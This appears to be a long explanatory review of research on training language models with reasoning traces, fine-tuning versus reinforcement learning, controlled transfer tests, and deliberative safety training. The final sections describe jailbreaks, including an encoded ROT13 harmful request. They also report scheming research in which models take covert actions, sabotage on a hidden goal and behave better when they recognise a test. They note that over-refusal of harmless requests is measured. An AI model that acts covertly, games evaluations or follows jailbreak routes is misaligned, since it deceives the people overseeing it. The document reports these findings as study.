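Li and colleagues' results show that a strong model can learn from traces with many local errors, much as models could use prompts with invalid examples, but gains nothing from traces whose steps no longer follow from one another. Their conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does is too strong. Replacing every digit did far more damage than any change to the steps, and altering a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4 points, about as much as several of the changes to content. Small differences may also be noise, since removing 20% of the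 keywords hurt more than removing half.

### How a thousand examples can be enough

The same study found that 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 16.7% to 56.7%. Other groups used much less data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that the s1 project used 1,000 examples and LIMO reported strong reasoning from 817. ("SFT" in the title stands for supervised fine-tuning, and "RL" for reinforcement learning.)

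A thousand solutions can't contain much of the mathematics needed for a competition. The usual explanation is that the model learned the mathematics in pretraining, and that training on the solutions gets it to use that knowledge by working at length, checking its results and trying another approach when one fails. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies for this view.

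Some of Li and colleagues' results fit it well. They let each original model try every problem in a set of olympiad questions several times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After fine-tuning, the models solved about as many problems in one attempt as they had in 2 to 16 attempts before. Training thus mostly taught the models to do reliably what they could already do occasionally. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained very little from the training.

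In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on 20,000 traces with almost no mathematical content. The traces come from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. Qwen3-32B wrote them, and they are full of trial and error.

| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
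|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 77.8% | 91.5% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.8% | 87.6% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| InternLM2.5-20B-Base | 53.7% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Countdown contains no geometry or number theory, so the two Qwen models must have already had the knowledge for most of the problems they newly solved. A general way of searching and checking carried over, but it is less clear that the traces taught even that, because base models can already have reasoning habits from pretraining, as Olmo-3-7B did. InternLM2.5-20B was weaker at math to begin with and gained almost nothing from the same traces.

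### The dispute over transfer

A model may learn to solve the training problems without learning a procedure that works when the rules change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under such a change. In their card game, the player has to reach 24 using each of four cards once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the current rule. For example, a jack, 7, 6 and 1 add up to 24 under the training rule but 25 under the test rule, where a correct answer is (11 − 7) × 6 × 1.

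The other task was to find a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B had a first round of fine-tuning, followed by either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, accuracy is the share of individual moves that were correct.

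| Task | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model could no longer follow the new navigation rule. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on every task, but only by 3 to 4 points on the card tasks. Much of the improvement depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Accuracy on the text version rose by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round. Reinforcement learning failed completely without the initial fine-tuning, because the base model's rambling answers couldn't be scored.

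Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to the training data. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so the model could ignore it. To test this, they gave models a new rule but graded them by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the card game with answers alone, had learned to play but ignored the rule in the prompt. It got 68% right when graded by the old rule and none right when graded by the new one.

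They then tried two remedies. They varied the rule from one training prompt to the next, and they included reasoning traces. The table gives Llama's results on the card game.

| Training | Same rule | Faces all count as 7 | Faces count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| Traces | 96% | 93% | 86% | 18% |
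| Traces, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 83% | 76% | 37% |

Varied rules made the model read the prompt, but it still couldn't calculate with card values above 10. On Chu and colleagues' test, in the fourth column, almost all the improvement came from the traces. Varied prompts mattered more in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. When the moves were named with arbitrary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B was right 22% of the time after training on traces, 84% after training on answers with varied prompts, and 100% with both.

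This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to cause memorization, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took the traces from a Qwen3-8B model that they had already trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also poor in places. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban problems after this training. Reinforcement learning still beat every kind of fine-tuning with Llama on five-card problems, which are harder than anything in the training. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, it scored 22% on those problems, while fine-tuning on traces scored 26% to 29%.

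### Training time, data and the newest comparisons

Some studies may also have stopped training too early. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics traces and tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, only a little better at programming and science, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, from 44.1% to 63.3% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions.

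Repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Early in training, the models wrote very long answers and kept exploring dead ends. Later answers were shorter and more accurate. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, kept writing very long answers throughout training and gained little or nothing.

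The source of the solutions also mattered. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to mathematics questions lowered its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Using Qwen3-32B's final write-ups for the same questions instead, without the exploratory reasoning before them, raised the score slightly, to 40.3%. Researchers who tested only the human solutions would have concluded that fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't transfer to programming.

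Models can also pick up unwanted behavior from worked solutions. After training on the full traces, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Phrases that justified complying, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of Qwen3-14B-Base's responses after this training, compared with 31.0% after training on the write-ups alone and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

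Hou and colleagues examined another difference between the methods, the amount of data each uses. With Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at every mathematics problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct trace. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on twelve sets of mostly non-mathematical tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one trace per problem did less well. Fine-tuning nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used as many correct traces as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It matched or beat reinforcement learning when about 98,000 traces with wrong answers were added.

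They think larger datasets help by including more of the rarely used solution methods. They had another model label the methods in each trace and found that models trained on more data used the rare methods more often, and successfully, on questions outside mathematics.

Part of the measured transfer may reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after fine-tuning on one Qwen3-14B trace per problem. Guessing would score far higher than 1.1%, so the scoring software probably couldn't read most of the fine-tuned model's answers. The score after reinforcement learning may be higher partly because that training preserved or taught a readable format.

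The newest results don't clearly favor either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' study, the best fine-tuning mixture averaged 42.6 on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and reinforcement learning averaged 42.5. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better on five reasoning tests when both methods used the same questions and number of updates, but they didn't match the total computation. However, *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models often fail on unfamiliar problems and on problems that combine familiar parts.

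For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) suggests filtering the fine-tuning data as a remedy. Reinforcement learning already filters its data in a way, because problems the model always or never solves produce no learning. Overall, the old slogan describes fine-tuning on narrow data better than fine-tuning in general. But the successful traces in these replies came from reasoning models or models trained by reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning may be good at passing on procedures that another method discovered.

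### How one model's traces serve another

A weaker teacher can produce better training data than a stronger one. Hou and colleagues generated one set of traces with Qwen3-14B and another with a version of the student already trained with reinforcement learning. The second set led to better results outside mathematics, and for Qwen2.5-7B the best mixture took 10% to 30% of its traces from the stronger model. Traces from a similar model are probably easier to fit because the student already assigns their wording fairly high probability. The choice of teacher doesn't always matter, though, as Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1.

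A trace can also help another model without training if it is included in the prompt. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four weaker open models the traces that three stronger ones had written for the same problems. With complete traces, the weaker models scored on average only 0.2 points below the stronger ones on AIME problems. Without these traces, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had solved only 16% of those problems.

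Such a model may simply be copying the answer from the end of the trace. To check, the researchers split each trace into ten parts, revealed them one at a time, and had the model answer immediately after each part. In 94.5% of the AIME cases where a model eventually succeeded, it first answered correctly only once the answer had appeared in the text.

When the model could continue the reasoning itself, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the trace. A partial trace can therefore give a weaker model a useful start, although the model could surely have solved some of these problems alone. On logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, the trace had revealed 83% of the parts on average by the first success when models had to answer immediately, but only 38% when they could keep reasoning.

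## Controlled tests of what a trained procedure transfers to

Researchers can rarely be sure that a test problem is new to a large language model, because they don't know everything in its training data. Some avoid this uncertainty by inventing an artificial task, generating all the data for it themselves, and often training a small model from scratch. They can then say exactly how a test problem differs from the training data. But these tasks are much simpler than most of what people use language models for.

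### Two operations on letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a setting of this kind called DataAlchemy. Each problem consists of a string of letters and the names of the operations to apply to it, in order. The main experiments use two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift moves the first letter to the end. Two operations on "APPLE" give:

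| Operations | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Rotate, shift | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Shift, shift | PPLEA | PLEAP |

The model has to write the string after the first operation, then the name of the remaining operation, then the final string. A response counts as an exact match only if all three are correct.

The models scored 100% when tested on the same pairs of operations they were trained on. The researchers then trained a model on the first three pairs in the table and tested it on the fourth, where it scored 0.01%. Its training data had included the shift as the first operation and as the second, but never as both in the same pair.

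The model always got the first step right and almost always got the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues think it copied the most similar solution from its training, where a rotation had always followed an initial shift. It would therefore turn PPLEA into CCYRN instead of PLEAP. The score of 0.01% fits this explanation, because rotating and shifting have the same effect on a few strings, such as ANAN, which becomes NANA either way. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so a model that always used the wrong operation would score about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

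The reverse mismatch also occurred. A model trained only on "rotate, shift" got every answer right on "shift, rotate" but every intermediate step wrong. It wrote NCCYR instead of PPLEA and still reached CCYRN, because these two operations give the same result in either order. Anyone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the model could follow the new order. The researchers repeated the test with a shift and a reversal, which spells the string backwards. The order of these operations does affect the result, and the model got both the steps and the answers wrong.

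Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but their training data allowed the mistake. "Shift, then do what the second name says" and "shift, then rotate" fit the three training pairs equally well. The model could have learned the general rule, since the pairs that began with a rotation required it to read the second name, but the training data didn't force it to. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in their card game, where a model ignored a rule in the prompt that had never changed during training.

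### New operations, lengths and formats

Accuracy was zero when the test included an operation the model had never seen. No learner could have done better, because operation names are arbitrary labels and nothing in the training data showed what the new one did.

Putting a known operation in a new position is more informative. A model trained only to rotate and then shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It got the first rotation right, writing UHFC, but then relabeled the second rotation as a shift and answered HFCU.

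Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Asked to rotate and shift the five letters IGLLQ, one model gave only four, TYYV, instead of TYYDV. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations also failed when that number changed.

Zhao and colleagues found that joining the training texts together and cutting them into segments helped the model handle new string lengths, which they attribute to the wider range of lengths it then saw. Padding every text to a fixed length with blanks did not help.

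To test altered formats, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the problem. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more tokens, and insertions reduced it most. Changes to the letters and the names of operations affected accuracy more than changes elsewhere. These results are weak evidence about reasoning, because some of the changes make the problem impossible to solve. For example, no solver can recover the second letter of a string if a meaningless token has replaced it.

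Fine-tuning generally repaired the failures on new operations and new pairs, even when only about 0.015% of the data was the unseen kind of problem. If the data covered every four-letter string once, that would be about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, because it only slightly widens the range of problems that count as familiar. But so few examples can't cover many strings, so the repaired model must have applied the new pair of operations to strings it had never seen them used on together. The model seems to have had very little left to learn, at least when it already knew both operations.

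### What the error bound can show

Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a limit on how badly a model can do on new problems. Suppose that the loss on a problem is never more than *B*, and that the model trained on *n* examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test problems. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of problems, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no problems.

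If the loss is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one, then *B* is 1. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 1%, Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the test error is at most about 12%. The bound therefore gives some assurance when the test problems are close to the training problems.

The bound can't show that a model will fail when the training and test distributions are far apart. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals the largest possible loss, so the bound allows any loss. In the test on a new pair of operations, Δ is 1, because none of the test problems could occur in training. Δ is also 1 for strings of five letters and for strings of fifty, so the bound can't predict which should be harder. A model that had learned both operations perfectly would also satisfy the bound.

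The proof also has a gap. The last term comes from an inequality for a model chosen before the examples are drawn, but a trained model depends on its examples. Under a second theorem, accuracy falls exponentially with the number of new parts in a problem. But the theorem assumes that each new part multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### Whether larger models do better

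Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that results from a model with about 600,000 parameters are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. As with the Tower of Hanoi tests, he argues that the task requires computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning models work in ordinary language and often change approach, while the letter task gives a model no alternatives to consider. Finally, he objects that the paper never compares models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field.

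Even so, a task without choices is a fair test of whether a model has learned a procedure. The objection about size is serious, and it is easier to test.

Zhao and colleagues published their study at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The current version covers models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, which all failed in much the same way. The researchers also fine-tuned two large pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B (2024) and Qwen3-14B (2025). The table shows how often these two gave an exact match.

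| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Pair with one new operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the problem | 32.3% | 10.0% |

These runs used the same letter task. Each model trained for 24,000 steps on batches of 128 problems, about 3 million in all, with very little variety in the operations. The results are good evidence that size alone doesn't prevent the failure when the training is this narrow, but much weaker evidence about how large models reason in general. Qwen3-14B can write long chains of thought in ordinary language, but the fine-tuning taught it to fill in a fixed two-step form. The published example problems also contain no explanation in words of what the operations do, so the experiment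 doesn't show whether either model could have followed one.

### Written steps compared with direct answers

The letter models learned from written steps, so the experiments don't show whether the models would have transferred better or worse without those steps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without written steps in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*.

One task is to count the ways to reach the end of a row of positions by moving one, two or three places at a time, when some positions are forbidden. Suppose there are five positions and the third is forbidden. There is one way to reach position 1 and two ways to reach position 2. The count for position 3 is 0 because it is forbidden. For each later position, the solver adds the counts for the three positions before it, which gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 for position 4 and 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 for position 5. Every step is the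 same kind of small sum, however long the row is.

The second task is to find the length of the longest increasing series within a list of numbers. For these two tasks, the researchers trained six-layer transformers from scratch. The third task is to work out the equations that connect several variables from their values, then apply the equations to new values. For this one, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model from 2024, and tested it with different numbers of variables and equations.

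| Task | Direct, in distribution | Direct, out of distribution | Steps, in distribution | Steps, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paths | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Increasing series | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, version 1 | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Equations, version 2 | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |

The paper summarizes the direct models' accuracy as about 80% in distribution and 10% outside it, but the figures in the table average 67% and 12%. Models that wrote out their steps did much better than either set of figures, even though they were scored more strictly, because their intermediate values also had to be right.

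The out-of-distribution tests for path counting and the increasing series were milder than the name suggests, because the test lengths fell between the training lengths. The path-counting models trained on rows of 20 and 40 positions and were tested on rows of 30. The increasing-series models trained on lengths of 4 and 16 and were tested on 10. These tests therefore don't measure generalization to longer problems. This makes it more striking that the direct models failed, reaching only about 30% at the new length even with 10 million training examples.

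Wang and colleagues also deleted steps at random from the training solutions. Models transferred best when the solutions kept all or 70% of their steps, and worse when they kept 30% or 50%. With 1,000 to 10,000 examples, models trained on complete solutions reached 55% to 75% accuracy outside the training distribution, while models trained on fewer steps stayed below 40%. They conclude that finer-grained steps improve transfer, but the experiment is better evidence that gaps harm transfer than that dividing a complete solution more finely would help. Random gaps differ from larger, regular steps because the model can't predict which steps to skip.

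The content of each step also mattered. In the equation tasks, some solutions repeated the information needed for a step just before that step. With this repetition, accuracy outside the training distribution was 94.7% on the first version and 95.2% on the second. Without it, accuracy was 12.6% and 55.8%. Zhou and colleagues' addition prompt used similar repetition, copying out the remaining digits at every step.

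### Twenty-three million logic statements

Complete steps do not always improve transfer. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found a case where they were least helpful on problems that need many steps. Their dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million logic statements, each with a proof written in Lean. The model has to decide whether a statement is always true.

One group of problems is about pigeons in holes. For example, if pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 3, and pigeon 2 is in hole 3, does it follow that both are in hole 2 or both are in hole 3? It doesn't, because pigeon 1 could be in hole 1. The reasoning trace for a problem records a systematic search for a proof, including dead ends. To show that a statement is false, the search has to try every option without finding a proof.

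The researchers call the number of steps a problem needs its depth, and the number of different statements of a given size the task's breadth. The title compares broad, shallow tasks to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette. The researchers fine-tuned several families of open models, either on the proofs or on the true-or-false answers alone. They trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model, using the 7-billion-parameter version for the pigeon problems and the 32-billion-parameter version for the others.

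| Statements | Shape of the task | Direct answer | With a proof | Proofs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of "and", "or" and "if" | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| "If" only | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether an item is on a list | Narrow, deeper | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeons in holes | Narrow, deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Writing a proof helped on the varied statements with short proofs. On the pigeon problems, direct answers scored 47 points higher on average than answers with a written proof, and Tong and colleagues report a largest gap of 50 points. The difference on lists was small. Checking whether an item is on a list doesn't require a sequence of steps, because a transformer can compare all the entries in parallel.

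The large gain on "if" statements comes partly from the choice of test problems. In training, 99% of these statements were true, while in the test 86% were false. The direct model had evidently learned to favor "true", since it recognized 91% of the true statements but only 27% of the false ones. If true and false statements count equally, the direct model scores 59% and the model that writes proofs scores between 67% and 70%, which shrinks the advantage from 42 points to about 10.

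The direct model scored 83.4% on the pigeon problems, but a program that always answered "false" would have scored higher, because about 87% of the test statements were false. The model could still tell many true and false statements apart, since it recognized every true statement and 81% of the false ones. However, it may not have learned anything general about pigeons and holes. The researchers made the 51,000 statements from only 36 sets of conditions by placing the brackets in every possible way, and moving the brackets doesn't change whether a statement is true. If the same conditions appeared in training and testing, the model could have learned which of the 36 are true.

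Nearly half of the attempts to write a pigeon proof ended without a verdict, mostly because the model reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. When it did give a verdict, it was right about 72% of the time, so most of the gap comes from unfinished searches.

The model could also reach the right verdict without carrying out the procedure correctly. The researchers checked 100 traces of each kind from a 7-billion-parameter model. On "if" statements, it gave the right verdict 59 times, but Lean could verify every step in only 23 of those traces. On pigeon problems, the figures were 48 and 30. The model labelled 15 of the pigeon statements true, but none of its proofs for them was valid.

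Proofs may have helped on varied statements only because the model learned more from them during training. To test this, the researchers took models already trained on proofs and continued training some copies to answer directly and others to write proofs. The median scores on mixed statements were 69% for direct answers and 82% with a proof. For "if" statements, they were 30% and 57%. Training on proofs was evidently not enough, and the model also had to write one when answering. Direct answers still scored higher on the lists and the pigeon problems.

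### Why long traces can lose

Tong and colleagues looked for an explanation in a simpler task that they could analyze mathematically. Symbols form separate chains, such as A → B → C → D → E, and the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. It trains on pairs that are close together in a chain, for example at most two places apart, and is tested on pairs further apart. Breadth is the number of chains, and depth is their length.

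A model trained on traces lists the other symbols in the second symbol's chain before it answers. For the new pair A and E, it writes A, B, C and D, and for the training pair A and C, it writes A, B, D and E. Including the pair in the question, both sequences contain the same symbols, with A appearing twice. The small transformer in this study ignores their order, so if it can answer the training question, it can also answer the new one. A direct model is given only the pair, and with more chains it learns to answer "no" too readily for pairs that are far apart. Its accuracy on these pairs falls roughly with the square of the number of chains.

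Long chains cause a different problem for the model that writes traces. To recognize a "yes", it has to notice that one symbol appears twice. This small model gives nearly equal weight to everything it has read, so the repeated symbol counts for less as the list grows. If *H* is the width of the network and *D* the length of a chain, the analysis suggests that

accuracy ≤ ½ + *c*√*H*/*D*

for some constant *c*. To handle chains twice as long, the network has to be about four times as wide. A direct model needs only about twice the width, so it can win when the chains are long and there are few of them.

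In the Kempner Institute's November summary, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar write that long traces "dilute the information needed to reach the right answer". This describes the chains well, but it doesn't explain most of the pigeon failures, because the analysis gives the model a complete and correct trace, and models working on pigeon problems often didn't finish theirs. The paper acknowledges that models may fail at the two tasks for different reasons. A larger transformer can also concentrate on the few symbols that matter, which would reduce the dilution.

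The pigeon result may also depend on the procedure used in training. The traces record an exhaustive search, which can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes. A model trained on a shorter method might finish more often. A model trained by reinforcement learning could also find shorter traces on its own, but the study used only fine-tuning on fixed proofs.

### Where the three studies agree

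In all three studies, models trained on written steps did very well on problems like those in training, but this was a poor predictor of how they would do on other problems. They transferred best when new problems broke down into kinds of steps they had practiced and the training had already varied the features that changed in the test.

Models transferred better to new lengths when their training included more varied lengths. Letter models trained on strings of one length scored zero at every other length. Path-counting models trained on two lengths reached 81% at a length in between. The logic models trained on proofs of many lengths and scored 88% on longer proofs of mixed statements. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern makes sense, because a model can treat length as fixed unless it varies in training and has to be worked out from the problem.

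The pigeon problems show that even complete, correct training traces may not help if the procedure comes to need too many steps for the model to finish. Wang and colleagues didn't test this limit, because their path-counting and series models had trained on problems longer than those in the test.

The letter task would be a good way to test the role of variety directly. With 20 operations instead of two, there would be 400 ordered pairs. Researchers could train models on 10, 100 or 390 of them to find how many a model needs before it can handle the rest.

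## Training models to reason from written safety rules

The letter models learned the wrong rule partly because it fit their training examples as well as the right rule did. Developers face the same problem when they train a model to behave safely. Examples of refused and answered requests show what a model should do but not why, and many rules would fit them. One remedy is to write the rules down and train the model to reason from them.

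### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and related models this way. Earlier methods often used written rules to score or label responses, but the model never trained on the rules themselves. Deliberative alignment trains it on reasoning that cites and applies them:

1. Developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
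2. They give it a request along with the safety rules for that kind of request, and it writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A judge model that can also see the rules scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and a judge with access to the rules supplies the reward.

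The model writes its training examples with the rules in the prompt, and the rules are removed before it is fine-tuned on them. It samples the reasoning and answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*), where *x* is the request and *s* is the text of the rules, but fine-tuning raises *p*(*y* | *x*). STaR likewise deleted its hints before training. Since the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn their content to predict it. People only have to write the rules, because the model writes the example responses.

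OpenAI's published example is a request written in ROT13, the same 13-place rotation used in the letter models' task. The user tells o1 to respond in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, a request for a way to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. It first calls this "disallowed or borderline disallowed" and then considers the policy. It reasons that running the site might be legal, but that helping somebody evade the police would break the rule against facilitating wrongdoing. It then considers the instruction to respond in plain text, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses in one sentence.

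### Results on harmful and harmless requests

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. XSTest measures over-refusal, using harmless requests that can look harmful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on StrongREJECT but fail XSTest. OpenAI reports that o1 improved on both.

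The other three models don't write long chains of thought before answering, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of reasoning at length. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that people had designed the jailbreaks against models without this training, and that new ones could target the chain of thought.

Deciding only whether to comply or refuse also proved too crude. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, describes how o3 responded to two requests for the same information, fully answering the innocently worded one and refusing the openly malicious one. OpenAI therefore changed the instructions used to write the training examples. The model now chooses among three kinds of response, including one that gives only general, non-operational guidance.

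OpenAI also reports strong generalization to safety problems unlike those in training. Encoded requests and requests in other languages are a good test of this because the rules stay the same while the wording changes completely. The ROT13 request shows that such generalization is possible, but OpenAI's announcement gives no success rates for encoded requests or other languages.

Research on open models suggests that safety training doesn't automatically transfer between languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, fine-tuning on a stronger model's refusals made every student model easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Results on languages absent from the training varied with the base model. The training examples contained refusals but no reasoning from rules. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety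 Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* suggests a further difficulty for reasoning. Models often reason in the language of the prompt, so a model trained only on English safety reasoning may have to apply it in a form it wasn't trained on. The post presents this as an interpretation of its results, not a proof.

### Rules against covert action

In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research applied deliberative alignment to dishonest behavior. They defined a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) includes a short version of the rules they taught. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat uncertain cases as violations, and refuse and alert people if it can't satisfy the rules. The model also may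 not justify breaking the rules by appealing to a greater good, or make exceptions for unfamiliar situations.

After this training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, across 26 sets of tests covering more than 180 simulated situations. Different researchers had built the tests independently of the training tasks, with different methods and for different uses, which makes them a much stronger test of transfer than new examples of the training tasks would have been.

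The improvement was smaller on conversations chosen to represent ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might, for instance, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception there fell by a factor of about 2, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a factor of about 30 on the main tests. OpenAI warns that the two tests measure different things, and doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

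Ignorance of the rules does not easily explain some of the remaining failures. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* describes cases where a model cited the rules correctly in its chain of thought but acted covertly anyway, and others where it misquoted them to justify the action. The researchers also gave one model a hidden goal to sabotage a hypothetical "GPT-5". The safety training suppressed the behavior, but adversarial prompts brought it back. When they trained another model further for performance alone, it acted covertly more often again and referred to the rules less.

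A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. After training, the models wrote more often that they were probably being evaluated. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the chains of thought, and less common when they added them. Recognizing a test therefore affected behavior, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. But the edits don't show how much of the 30-fold reduction came from recognizing the tests. Reinforcement learning unrelated to safety also made models recognize tests more often, so the problem isn't specific to training on rules.

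### Safety reasoning in open models

Open models let researchers compare training data more freely. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. They varied the reasoning in the responses to harmful requests. In one version, the reasoning followed a template with eight categories, such as harassment and privacy, and included a verdict on the request for each category before the answer. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

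| Reasoning in the examples | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| None, only a fixed refusal | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse firmly | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
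| Template filled in by GPT-4o | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The template worked about as well as long reasoning, but it made the models refuse 6% to 15% of harmless requests, up from less than 3%. Training on refusals without reasoning made Qwen3-14B the hardest model to attack, but lowered its score on a set of programming problems from 63.9% to 25.9%.

Training on DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning did so little good mainly because of one pattern in it. The reasoning would reject the harmful core of a request, such as how to make a bomb, but still consider playing the character that the jailbreak specified. A safety filter passed these examples because they contained nothing harmful. Removing every other risky pattern from the data didn't make the trained model safer, but when Zhang and colleagues removed this one as well, the success rate of attacks fell from 45% to 21%. The model had apparently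 learned to hesitate over such requests, even though every example ended safely.

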